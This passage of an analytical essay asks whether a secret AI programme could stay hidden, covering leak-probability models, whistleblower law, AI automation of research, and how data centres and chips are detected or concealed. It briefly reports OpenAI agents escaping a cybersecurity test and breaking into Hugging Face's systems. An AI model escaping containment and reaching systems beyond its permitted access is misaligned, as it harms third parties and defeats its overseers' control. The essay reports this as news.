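N is the number of people who know the secret, and p is the chance that a given person reveals it in a year. (1 − p)^N is the chance that all of them keep quiet for a year, so the expression in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them reveals it. The model uses that chance as a steady yearly rate of leaks. The function exp, which raises the constant e (about 2.718) to a power, converts the rate into a probability over t years.

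If p is 0.000004, or four in a million, and there are 1,000 insiders, the chance that everyone keeps quiet for a year is about 0.996, so the yearly rate is about 0.004. Over five years this adds up to 0.02, which gives about a 2 per cent chance of exposure. With 125,000 insiders, roughly the Manhattan Project's peak staff, the yearly rate is about 0.39 and the chance of exposure within three years is 69 per cent.

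| Insiders (N) | Years (t) | Yearly chance per person (p) | Chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.000004 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.00004 | 18% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.000245 | 66% |
| 300 | 5 | 0.000245 | 30% |
| 125,000 | 3 | 0.000004 | 69% |

For 1,000 people, the answer ranges from "almost certainly safe" to "probably exposed" depending on p, so the source of p matters a great deal. Grimes estimated it from three scandals: the NSA's PRISM programme, the Tuskegee study (in which American health officials left black men with syphilis untreated to observe them), and faulty forensic science at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had reached at least a 50 per cent chance of exposure by the time it came out, and solved for p. PRISM, with 30,000 people over six years, gave 0.00000409. The FBI case, with 500 people over six years, gave 0.000245, sixty times higher.

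Grimes used the lowest value, which favours the conspirators. At that value, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with only a 5 per cent chance of exposure. A government that needed just eighteen months could let in roughly 8,500 people at the same risk, enough to staff a large AI laboratory. The model therefore gives a low chance of exposure for an AI programme of realistic size, although people cite it to show that big secrets fail. It does give that result for a moon-landing hoax, which would have involved hundreds of thousands of conspirators.

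Grimes (2016) fixed an error in the paper's treatment of shrinking groups in *Correction*, published five weeks after the paper. The original curves showed the chance of exposure falling as old conspirators died, which is impossible because an exposed secret cannot become secret again. When N changes, one has to integrate the rate over time. The formula above still holds for a constant N, the case on which the paper's conclusions rested. Before the correction, one reader had also objected to the values Grimes put into the model, calling them "completely unsupportable" in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016).

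The correction leaves another flaw in the formula, which uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as the expected number of leaks. The rate can therefore never exceed one leak a year, however many people know. If a million people each had a four-in-a-million chance of leaking in a year, we would expect four leaks in the first year, and the chance of none would be about 2 per cent, but the formula gives 37 per cent. The two methods nearly agree for a few thousand insiders at the lower values of p, so the flaw matters little here.

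### What is wrong with p

In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, the philosopher Hagen (2022) criticises Grimes's choice of cases. All three secrets came out, so the sample, like any list of famous secrets, excludes those that were kept. If for every PRISM there were nine other programmes of the same size that stayed hidden for the same six years, the true p would be about a tenth of what PRISM alone suggests. Grimes concedes that his choice of cases may bias p upwards, but thinks his other assumptions more than compensate.

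One of those assumptions concerns how many people knew the secret. The PRISM estimate uses 30,000, the entire staff of the NSA, though most of them presumably knew nothing about the programme. If only 300 knew, p would be about a hundred times higher. Grimes deliberately chose the large number because it gives the lowest p. Hagen objects that an institution's size is a poor guide to how many people inside it know a particular secret.

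Grimes got the p of four in a million by dividing the risk among everyone in the organisation, whether or not they knew the secret. If compartmentation would leave only 300 people with the full picture of an AI programme, an analyst who sets N to 300 should also use a p fitted only to those who knew, which would be much higher. Keeping the original p would understate the risk of a leak.

The model also assumes that leaks are independent. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, a later paper that uses the corrected formula, calls the process "memoryless", meaning that past events don't affect the chance of a future leak. But insiders are influenced by what happens to one another. Thomas Drake, an NSA employee, took his concerns about surveillance to Congress and later to a newspaper reporter, and the government prosecuted him. Snowden has said that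 he learned from Drake's experience. A prosecution may frighten many insiders into silence but persuade one of them to take documents when he leaves.

Shared events can also change everyone's mind at once. Engineers who believe they are building a defence against foreign attack may keep quiet for years, then learn that their employer is using the system against their fellow citizens. Leaks would then come in clusters. For a given average number of leaks, clustering makes complete silence more likely, so the formula would overstate the risk in quiet years and understate it after a scandal.

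The most damaging objection is to Grimes's third premise, that one leak ends the secret. Hagen shows that this was false even of PRISM, one of Grimes's own cases. In 2006 Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Drake and another NSA employee, Bill Binney, came forward too. The press reported some of this and Congress took an interest, but little changed until Snowden produced documents. In the Tuskegee study, the doctors had even published their results in medical journals. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the study in 1972, had tried several times before anyone paid attention.

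The Manhattan Project shows roughly how much more often people talk about a secret than expose it. Its security staff handled more than 1,500 leaks in about three years, among a workforce that never exceeded 125,000. That is at least 0.4 per cent per worker per year, a thousand times Grimes's figure. So p has to be the chance of a leak that convinces people, which is far lower than the chance that somebody talks.

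Someone who leaked a secret AI programme would find it hard to convince people of what its model could do. Rumours about remarkable unreleased models are common, and most people have learned to ignore them. A photograph of a server room doesn't show what a model can do, and test results are easy to fake. The leaker would need to provide a large number of internal documents, access to the model for an outside expert, or the model's weights. It would be easier to prove that the programme exists, since a contract or a badge might be enough.

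### Traces that people leave without talking

A programme can lose its secrecy even if everyone in it keeps quiet, because the people it hires had colleagues, publications and public careers. Flerov noticed the American bomb effort when physicists stopped publishing. An observer today could track who has left a company, who has stopped attending conferences, and who has stopped publishing.

Researchers also drop out of public view for ordinary reasons. They join start-ups in "stealth mode", take jobs at companies that publish little, or retire on the money from their shares. If 1,000 researchers matter, and between 40 and 80 of them go quiet in an ordinary year, a secret programme that hired 20 would be lost in the normal variation, while one that hired 200 would be obvious to anyone keeping count. But who leaves and where they go can reveal more than how many leave. If those 20 all specialised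 in the same training method and moved to the same part of Maryland, their former colleagues would start to wonder.

A government could provide a cover story, such as a civilian research institute or a robotics project that plausibly needs the same experts. If it knew that outsiders were tracking careers, it could also keep publishing harmless papers under its recruits' names. Each precaution takes time and brings more people into the secret.

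Security clearance also leaves traces. An investigation for Top Secret access commonly takes months, and investigators interview the applicant's friends, neighbours and colleagues. The interviewees don't learn what the job is, but if 300 researchers from a handful of companies applied within a few months, investigators would have to question much of the field about their colleagues. The government could clear people more slowly, which would delay the work, or let them start before the checks were complete, which would increase the risk of admitting a spy.

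Citizenship is a bigger obstacle. With narrow exceptions, only US citizens can hold an American security clearance, and by the measure mentioned earlier, nearly half of the leading AI researchers are originally from China. Some have become American citizens, but having relatives abroad can delay or block a clearance. A secret American programme would therefore have to do without many of the best researchers. China has less of a problem because so many of the leading researchers are Chinese, though it would have to explain why some had stopped replying to their foreign co-authors.

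The foreign nationals matter even if the state takes over a company's project and nobody changes jobs. Suppose the core team has 500 people and 150 of them cannot get clearance, so they lose access to the project. They know what the model could do when they left, can guess why they were removed, and have never signed a government non-disclosure agreement. The company's confidentiality terms would still bind them, but breaking those is much less serious than leaking classified information. Removing them would protect the programme's future secrets, but it would also put 150 well-informed people outside it.

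Job advertisements are weaker evidence, because they show only that secret work exists, which nobody denies. When an AI company asks for engineers with Top Secret clearance, the most likely explanation is that the Pentagon uses commercial models for classified work, as it has already announced.

### What protection an insider has

How likely insiders are to speak up depends partly on what would happen to them afterwards. In the United States, the consequences are different for an intelligence officer and an engineer at an AI company.

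The Whistleblower Protection Act does not cover the intelligence agencies. Their staff and contractors use the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, which lets them take an "urgent concern" to an inspector general. The inspector general has fourteen days to decide whether the complaint is credible, and the head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the intelligence committees in Congress. A 2012 presidential directive and later laws forbid reprisals, including revoking a security clearance, but the employee generally has to seek a remedy within the executive branch rather than in court.

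Under the 1998 act, an urgent concern can be a serious abuse, a breach of the law or a false statement to Congress, but not a difference of opinion about public policy. An analyst who discovers that a secret AI programme is breaking surveillance law therefore has a protected way to report it, but one who thinks a lawful programme is reckless may not. None of these laws protects someone who gives classified documents to a journalist. That is a crime, and American courts do not accept the public interest as a defence.

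Company employees risk less, but they have little legal protection. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes protections that vary with the employer, the state and the kind of danger reported. Federal law protects government employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. For private employees, it mostly protects reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing, and a dangerous AI model may not break any law. Most state laws also cover only illegal acts, though New York's is an exception. California's SB 53 covers AI safety, but only where the danger is catastrophic, which it defines as more than fifty deaths or injuries or a billion dollars of damage. A law on defence contractors protects staff at companies working for the Pentagon who report a danger to Congress or an inspector general, but it exempts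 work for the intelligence agencies.

Companies can also use money to keep people quiet. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. His refusal suggests that some AI researchers will give up large sums to speak. That June he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter complaining that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. But the thirteen complained about the agreements only in general terms and did not publish the information they covered.

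Three Republican and three Democratic senators proposed a remedy in May 2025, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would forbid AI companies from punishing employees, former employees or contractors for reporting security weaknesses, violations of federal law, or serious dangers to the public. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups have endorsed the bill in a letter. In late September 2026 its main sponsor, Chuck Grassley, tried to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

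Other routes through Congress have stalled too:

- **The annual defence bill.** In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment. But a 50–46 vote was not enough to bring the Senate's defence bill to the floor, according to POGO, a group that monitors the federal government, so the final negotiations may start from a committee text without floor amendments. By mid-November the future of the whole bill was in doubt, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).
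- **The Great American AI Act.** This draft from the House included whistleblower protections, as Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* describes. Its sponsors split it into separate bills, and none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The part on frontier safety would also replace state laws such as California's.
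- **Government contractors.** The House put a separate bill to widen their protection on its calendar for 30 November, according to Newsroom America.

Any of these bills that has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse with the current Congress.

Even if the AI bill passed, it would do little to help the public learn of a classified programme, because it protects only reports made inside the company or to the authorities. AIWI, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, wants Congress to add protection for public disclosure when other channels have failed or the danger is imminent. With a good official channel, Congress would learn more, but a public leak might become less likely. Drake went to a reporter only after official channels had failed him, and an insider who gets a proper hearing from a congressional committee has less reason to do the same.

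China offers insiders no comparable protection, and its press could not print the story. A Chinese engineer who thought the programme was wrong would have to reach a foreign journalist or government, and might wait years for the chance. Pasechnik had worked on germ weapons for well over a decade before he defected on a trip abroad. A value of p fitted to American scandals is therefore too high for public exposure in China, though nobody has the data to say by how much.

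### Replacing insiders with AI

The first premise of the argument may be getting weaker. If AI systems can do much of AI research, a secret programme needs fewer people, and software agents have no personal ties to journalists. At the highest value of p in the table, cutting the team from 1,000 to 300 reduces the five-year chance of exposure from 66 to 30 per cent.

The leading companies have published figures that seem to support this. Anthropic (2026) reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. OpenAI (2026) announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined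 research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days.

These are the companies' measurements of their own products. Humans supervise the work Claude leads, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). In an independent test, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, 2026). The agents managed all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

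If AI writes a large share of the code, that also does not mean an equally large cut in staff. Suppose that programming takes up half of a team's time and AI takes over 80 per cent of it. Even if checking the code took no time, the team would shrink by only 40 per cent, from 1,000 people to 600, and the chance of exposure in the example would fall from 66 per cent to about 50. To get down to 300, AI would also have to do much of the work of planning, judging results and repairing failed training runs. That may happen within a few years. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

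Each person who remained in a team of 300 would probably understand more of the whole project than each of 3,000 specialists did, and so would have more to reveal. Compartmentation is also weaker in a small team because each person has to take on a larger piece of the work.

A secret government team of three hundred people with the best available AI agents might match what a company of thousands achieved in 2024, but by then it would be competing with companies that had thousands of people and the same agents. A small team could reach a fixed level of capability more easily than before, but keeping up with the frontier would still be hard unless it started with a better model than anyone else had. It would probably have to get that model from a company, whose staff would know about the transfer.

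AI agents can also give a programme away by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its agents were probably responsible. A classified programme could keep its agents on a closed network, which would make an escape much less likely. If agents escaped anyway, the victim's security staff might be the first to find evidence of the programme, and they would have no duty to keep it secret.

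## Whether chips, power and buildings would give a programme away

Even a programme with few insiders, all of them loyal, would need equipment. A frontier model needs many chips, which use electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat. Removing that heat from the building takes cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Critics of the idea that a programme could stay hidden point out that outsiders could observe each of these steps. But each also has an innocent explanation, because companies are openly building the same things all over the world.

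| What it needs | Trace | Who could notice | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Orders, shipments, shortages for other buyers | Manufacturers, export officials, rival customers | A cloud company buying for its clients |
| Electricity | Substations, power lines, gas turbines | Utility staff, regulators, neighbours | A factory |
| Cooling | Fans, towers, warm roofs or water | Anyone who buys the right satellite image | A chemical works or commercial data centre |
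| Construction | Cleared land, permits, lorries, building workers | Local officials, residents, satellite companies | A warehouse or military depot |
| Money | Budget growth, contracts, suppliers' revenue | Legislators, auditors, investors | Other secret spending, or a company's own investment |

The physical argument is much better at showing that outsiders would notice a large site than that they would know what it was for.

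### How much power a programme would need

A hundred thousand H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts (MW), according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), a catalogue from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. At that rate, 500,000 H100s would draw about 650 MW. According to the catalogue, the work chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. After four years it would be about 6.6 times as high (1.6⁴), so the same computing would need about 100 MW.

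At 650 MW, the programme would have the fourth-largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, a research institute that maps such sites. Epoch's researchers warn that they may miss data centres below a certain size, and a 100 MW site would be close to that size.

Real sites have not improved as fast as this calculation assumes. The table uses Epoch's estimates of the power for computing equipment, which leave out cooling and other overheads that typically add 20 to 50 per cent.

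| Hardware or site | Power | H100-equivalents | Watts for each | Power for 500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 servers | 130 MW | 100,000 | 1,300 | 650 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1,270 | 630 MW |
| Colossus 2, Memphis (SpaceXAI) | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 850 | 430 MW |
| Stargate, Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 810 | 400 MW |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2,100 | 1,050 MW |

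The H100 came out in 2022. In the four years since, the best of these sites have cut the power per H100-equivalent from about 1,300 watts to a little over 800. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the site figures include network equipment that the 130 MW figure excludes, but the gain is still much less than 6.6-fold. One reason is that a site opening this year holds chips designed a few years ago. For now, an American programme of 500,000 H100-equivalents would need at least 400 MW. A Chinese one using Huawei's chips would need more than a gigawatt (1,000 MW), as much as the largest known site in the world.

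Efficiency also helps only if a programme needs no more than a fixed amount of computing. The power record for a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. To keep up with the leading companies, a programme would have to use more power every year, however efficient its chips became. The next section considers whether a programme that fell behind could still matter.

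A full national effort would be far larger. In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) imagine that the US government pools the private sector's chips and spends as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. They estimate that it could have 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, drawing 7.4 gigawatts. That is seven times the power of the largest known site, and more than New York City uses on average.

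Even 7 gigawatts is probably too low. It implies about 270 watts per H100-equivalent, a third of the figure at Colossus 2. At Colossus 2's efficiency the project would need about 23 gigawatts, more than the computing equipment at all 96 sites in Epoch's database uses combined. Chips bought in 2027 will be more efficient than Colossus 2's, so the requirement presumably lies between 7 and 23 gigawatts. Berg and Ho do not say how secret the project would be, but it is hard to think of a cover story for a single site of even 7 gigawatts.

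### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centres

Epoch AI's researchers usually start from a lead. Its *Methodology* lists news reports, company announcements, commercial databases and social media among their sources. The *New York Times* first alerted them to Amazon's sites in Mississippi, and they came across an Amazon site and a Microsoft site while looking for one of Meta's.

Analysts who know only the county look for freshly cleared land in free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, then buy sharper pictures. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: cooling machinery on the roof or beside the walls, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. Permits can supply the address and the planned number of buildings. Backup generators usually burn diesel, so the owner normally needs an air-pollution permit, which lists how many generators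 there are and how powerful they are.

The researchers then use the cooling machinery to estimate the power, since companies often do not publish it. As one of them explains in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, power can in turn be related to computing capacity and cost. They count the cooling units and measure the fans. A statistical model, built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into the heat that each unit can remove. Two formulas do the rest:

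IT power = heat removed per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × overhead for servers and networks)

IT power is the power for computing equipment. The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. The researchers choose the power per chip by working out which chips the owner was probably installing at the time. For example, a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 probably contains Nvidia B200s.

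At a Google building in Omaha, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, almost exactly what a permit implied.

Results are not always this good. The product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be double the estimate or half of it. When the researchers had another figure to compare, the model gave between 77 and 118 per cent of it, but this was a generous test because they had tuned the model on some of the same data. Their broader analysis suggests that an estimate of IT power is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. Misidentifying the machinery causes bigger errors. When the researchers mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

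An estimate with a 40 per cent margin of error can distinguish a 100 MW site from a 650 MW one, but it would not reveal whether the owner had added 20,000 secret chips to a building that already held 100,000.

### What the maps leave out

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 79 per cent. Coverage has grown quickly since 2025, when Epoch's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* described 13 American sites with about 15 per cent of the world total.

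Most of the missing half is not secret. Much of it presumably belongs to companies whose sites are too small, too old or too far away for the researchers to have reached yet. A secret site could go unnoticed among them. Epoch's total for the world had reached 20 million H100-equivalents earlier in 2026. If the world has at least that many, more than ten million are missing from the map, and a programme of 500,000 would be less than 5 per cent of those.

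The 46 per cent also doesn't measure Epoch's chance of finding a hidden site, because its researchers found most of their sites after somebody had mentioned them, and a government would try to prevent that. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by an analyst who worked on Epoch's project, concludes that ordinary satellite pictures are poorly suited to finding data centres from scratch. They are better for following construction at a known site. In April 2025, for example, the builder of a data centre in the United Arab Emirates said its steel structures were complete, but pictures showed that it had not yet finished the foundations.

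Epoch warns that many sites under 100 MW could together provide significant computing without appearing in the database. The Federation of American Scientists points out that smaller centres can also occupy existing buildings, so there may be no new construction to see. Epoch also warns that Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, even though one such building can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. It expects this design to become less practical as chips run hotter.

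Even a perfect analysis of a building may not reveal who uses it. AI companies rent computing from cloud companies, and the arrangement for a particular site is often secret for ordinary commercial reasons. A government could also be the customer, and it would not need to hide the building, just as the National Reconnaissance Office did not hide its headquarters, which passed for a contractor's offices.

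Electricity records can provide some of the missing information. A utility has to know where a large new load is, and Memphis's utility published an annotated satellite picture of the substations for xAI's first Colossus site. Neighbours also notice large sites. The authorities had offered xAI permits for 15 temporary gas turbines there, but by April 2025 photographs from a specially arranged flight had shown 35. After complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines.

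The people who exposed the turbines were worried about air pollution, regardless of what the computers were doing. A secret programme might attract the same attention even if nobody suspected its purpose. Governments can avoid some of this by building on a military base, where the public cannot get close and tight security is normal. Commercial satellites can still photograph the base, and may soon show heat from its buildings too. HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, records heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, which should be fine enough to show warm roofs and cooling equipment.

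### A Chinese site seen from above

Huawei's Horinger data centre, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, shows how much outsiders can learn about a site in a country that publishes little. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates from satellite pictures, company statements and the chips available that it cost $6.4 billion, and projects that it will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. Coloured streaks in a picture from August 2026 showed that some of the cooling-tower fans were turning, so Epoch AI concluded that one building was in use.

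In a November 2026 report, Epoch put Horinger's capacity at only 7 per cent of Colossus 2's. This is evidence about Huawei's chips but only weak evidence about China's total capacity, because Horinger was already known and the pictures don't rule out larger sites elsewhere. Globaïa's *The Build-out* reports that only three of the 86 sites Epoch had mapped by September were in China, and attributes this to the limits of open sources. According to Hanso's *More Than Meets the AI* (2025), China had 633 large and very large data centres in 2023. Most of them probably had few or no AI chips, but an analyst looking for one secret AI site would have to rule them out.

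Nor could pictures of Horinger show whether the Chinese army uses part of it.

### Hiding the heat

A government that expected satellites to look for cooling towers might put its chips under the sea, where the water carries the heat away. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, September 2026) examines whether a state could do this with the equivalent of 100,000 H100 chips. It estimates that the cluster would need 150 to 200 MW and fill 75 to 100 sealed pods, spread over two to nine hectares of seabed.

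Existing underwater data centres are tiny by comparison. Microsoft ran 864 servers in a capsule on the seabed off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. They ran on 240 kilowatts and did not include the graphics chips that most AI training uses. Fewer than 1 per cent of the servers failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander runs commercial underwater pods off Hainan.

Maintenance would be the main difficulty for a data centre in sealed pods on the seabed. Supplying electricity would be easy by comparison, because undersea cables already carry gigawatts, and so would cooling. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 would be interrupted about every half-hour. Many common faults need somebody to unplug a part or clean a cable, which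 nobody could do inside a sealed pod. The operator would have to install many spare chips and connections and accept long delays.

Once running, the cluster would be hard to detect by its heat. The paper's calculation is simple:

Temperature rise = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × width of the cluster × depth of water that mixes)

Warming a cubic metre of seawater by one degree takes about four million joules. If a cluster releasing 200 MW is 100 metres wide and warms the top 10 metres of water, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the rise to 0.3°C. Coastal currents are usually faster, and the sea's surface temperature naturally varies by at least 0.3°C.

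Sound is a slightly better clue. Transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a floating microphone might pick up the hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. But the microphone would usually have to be inside the other country's territorial waters, and ships and wind farms hum at the same frequencies.

The installation would be much easier to see. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay a large enough power cable. Outsiders can track these ships, and satellites can watch the few shipyards that build suitable pressure vessels. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state could probably hide its chips more easily in a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians could reach them and equipment could arrive on normal lorries.

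An underground site would still have to get rid of its heat, but its owner could explain the digging as mining or military work. Beijing Military City shows how ambiguous such a site can be. It is a high-security complex of about 1,500 acres in south-west Beijing, roughly ten times the size of the Pentagon, and the *Financial Times* has reported signs of underground construction there. Webster suggests in *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* that it could conceal a huge data centre. The site has plenty of room, its official purpose justifies heavy security, and he thinks a nearby lake could provide cooling and partly mask the heat.

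Webster says there is no public evidence of large-scale AI computing there, and adds that the Communist Party would hide any evidence if it were running such a programme. That is true, but then a lack of evidence could never count against his theory. The size, the guards and the digging are what one would expect of a command bunker, which Webster thinks the complex probably is, so they are weak evidence that it also holds a data centre.

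The lake adds little support to his theory either. Teague and colleagues calculate that even 150 MW would warm calm fresh water by about 0.7°C, and by up to 2.4°C in summer, when only the top layer mixes. They rule out lakes and sheltered inlets for this reason. A large cluster at Beijing Military City would need power lines and substations far beyond what a headquarters uses, and it would need either cooling machinery or a lake that it would noticeably warm. Nobody has publicly shown evidence of any of these.

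### What the money would reveal

Epoch estimates that an AI data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. 500,000 H100-equivalents would therefore cost about $16 billion at Colossus 2's efficiency, or about $25 billion on the original H100 hardware.

The two American intelligence programmes received $109 billion between them for fiscal year 2026. A $16 billion site paid for over two years would take about 7 per cent of that each year. It would be a big purchase for any agency, but it would fit easily inside the $19 billion increase that the Pentagon has requested for military intelligence in 2027. There is no evidence that the increase is for such a site, but the published totals cannot rule it out.

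Published budget figures can rule out a secret programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. Berg and Ho put peak annual spending on those projects at about $122 billion and $244 billion, respectively, in today's dollars. Either would exceed the whole published intelligence budget, so the money would have to come from elsewhere, and Congress would have to be told something.

Private spending is much larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). That is more than six times the two intelligence totals combined, although not all of it is for AI. Epoch calculates that American investment in AI data centres and their equipment reached 1.4 per cent of national income in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 per cent. Spending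 on the Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4 per cent and on Apollo at 0.8 per cent.

An intelligence agency could not match these companies' spending without a very visible increase in its budget. But a $16 billion site would be only about 2 per cent of what the four companies are spending, and investors already expect them to build such sites. The best place to hide the cost of a government data centre is therefore on a company's books. The company's executives, and perhaps its auditors, would then know about it.

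### Following the chips

Intelligence agencies can use methods that Epoch cannot. Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of many of them. They give a "high" rating, meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, to satellite images of visible light or heat, human sources such as spies and whistleblowers, and tracing payments. They estimate that each would take less than a year to set up. Their catalogue also includes studying power grids, intercepting communications, tracking where AI experts move, and using instruments to detect underground building, though those instruments may not distinguish a data centre from any other tunnel.

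These ratings are optimistic. They assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of them. They also measure how easily a government could start using a method, not how likely it would be to find anything.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that searches would reliably find secret data centres. A state could divide 100,000 chips among twenty sites of 5,000. Each site would use about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already had more than 10 MW. Google has trained a leading model across several data centres, so splitting the work is possible, though harder when the sites are far apart or poorly connected. Scher and Thiergart think a determined state would pay for this if it added 30 per cent to the cost.

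One recommendation is to track the chips, preferably from the factory. All advanced AI chips come from fewer than twenty plants, wherever they end up. Full tracking would require governments to agree to registers and inspections. Without these, outsiders have to use company accounts, customs cases and leaks to estimate how many chips a country has.

For the United States, this would tell the public very little. If Nvidia sold half a million chips to a cloud company that was secretly working for the government, they would look like any other sale. For China, where American export controls limit the supply, the estimates are more useful but extremely uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up four sources:

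| Source of China's computing | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Foreign chips rented remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the computing needs of China's AI models, also came to about 2.8 million. The agreement is encouraging, but ChinaTalk says the figure is unlikely to be accurate to much better than a factor of ten. A reader pointed to a Chinese official's claim of 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That would be about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the official was counting 16-bit operations, or about half as many if he or she was counting 8-bit operations, as ChinaTalk does.

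Smuggled chips are especially hard to count because both buyer and seller hide the sale. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated that 140,000 were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 17,500 to 780,000. For 2025, ChinaTalk first estimated 240,000 H100-equivalents. It raised that estimate by 30 per cent, to 312,000, after news of a criminal case over an alleged plot by executives at the server company Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China.

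A secret Chinese programme with 500,000 H100-equivalents would therefore fall well within the margin of error of the total, but it would be difficult to assemble. The state is very unlikely to train a secret model on computers rented from foreign companies, so it would have to use the roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents inside China. The programme would need more than a quarter of them, when Chinese AI companies are already short of chips. Those companies would notice the loss, though they might not know where the chips had gone. Even if the programme got every smuggled chip in the central estimate, it would still be 48,000 H100-equivalents short.

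Larger legal imports would make hiding easier. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit* considers a scenario in which the United States exports three million H200s, a newer Nvidia chip, to China in a year. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so this would roughly double ChinaTalk's total, and a secret programme could take 500,000 chips with much less effect on everyone else. Domestic production is unlikely to help as much soon, because Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

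## Whether a small or disguised programme could still matter

People who believe in a hidden programme can fairly reply to the physical argument that a government could build something too small to stand out, or work in a building that everyone takes for a company's. Neither would show up in most of the satellite evidence. But companies working openly would have far more chips, so it isn't obvious that such a programme could achieve anything worth hiding.

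### How much China could hide under a deal

The most detailed public attempt to put numbers on this is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo. It recommends, rather than predicts, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development and delay superintelligence until 2040. Since neither government trusts the other, the plan has to work even if one of them cheats, so the paper estimates how much a cheat could get away with.

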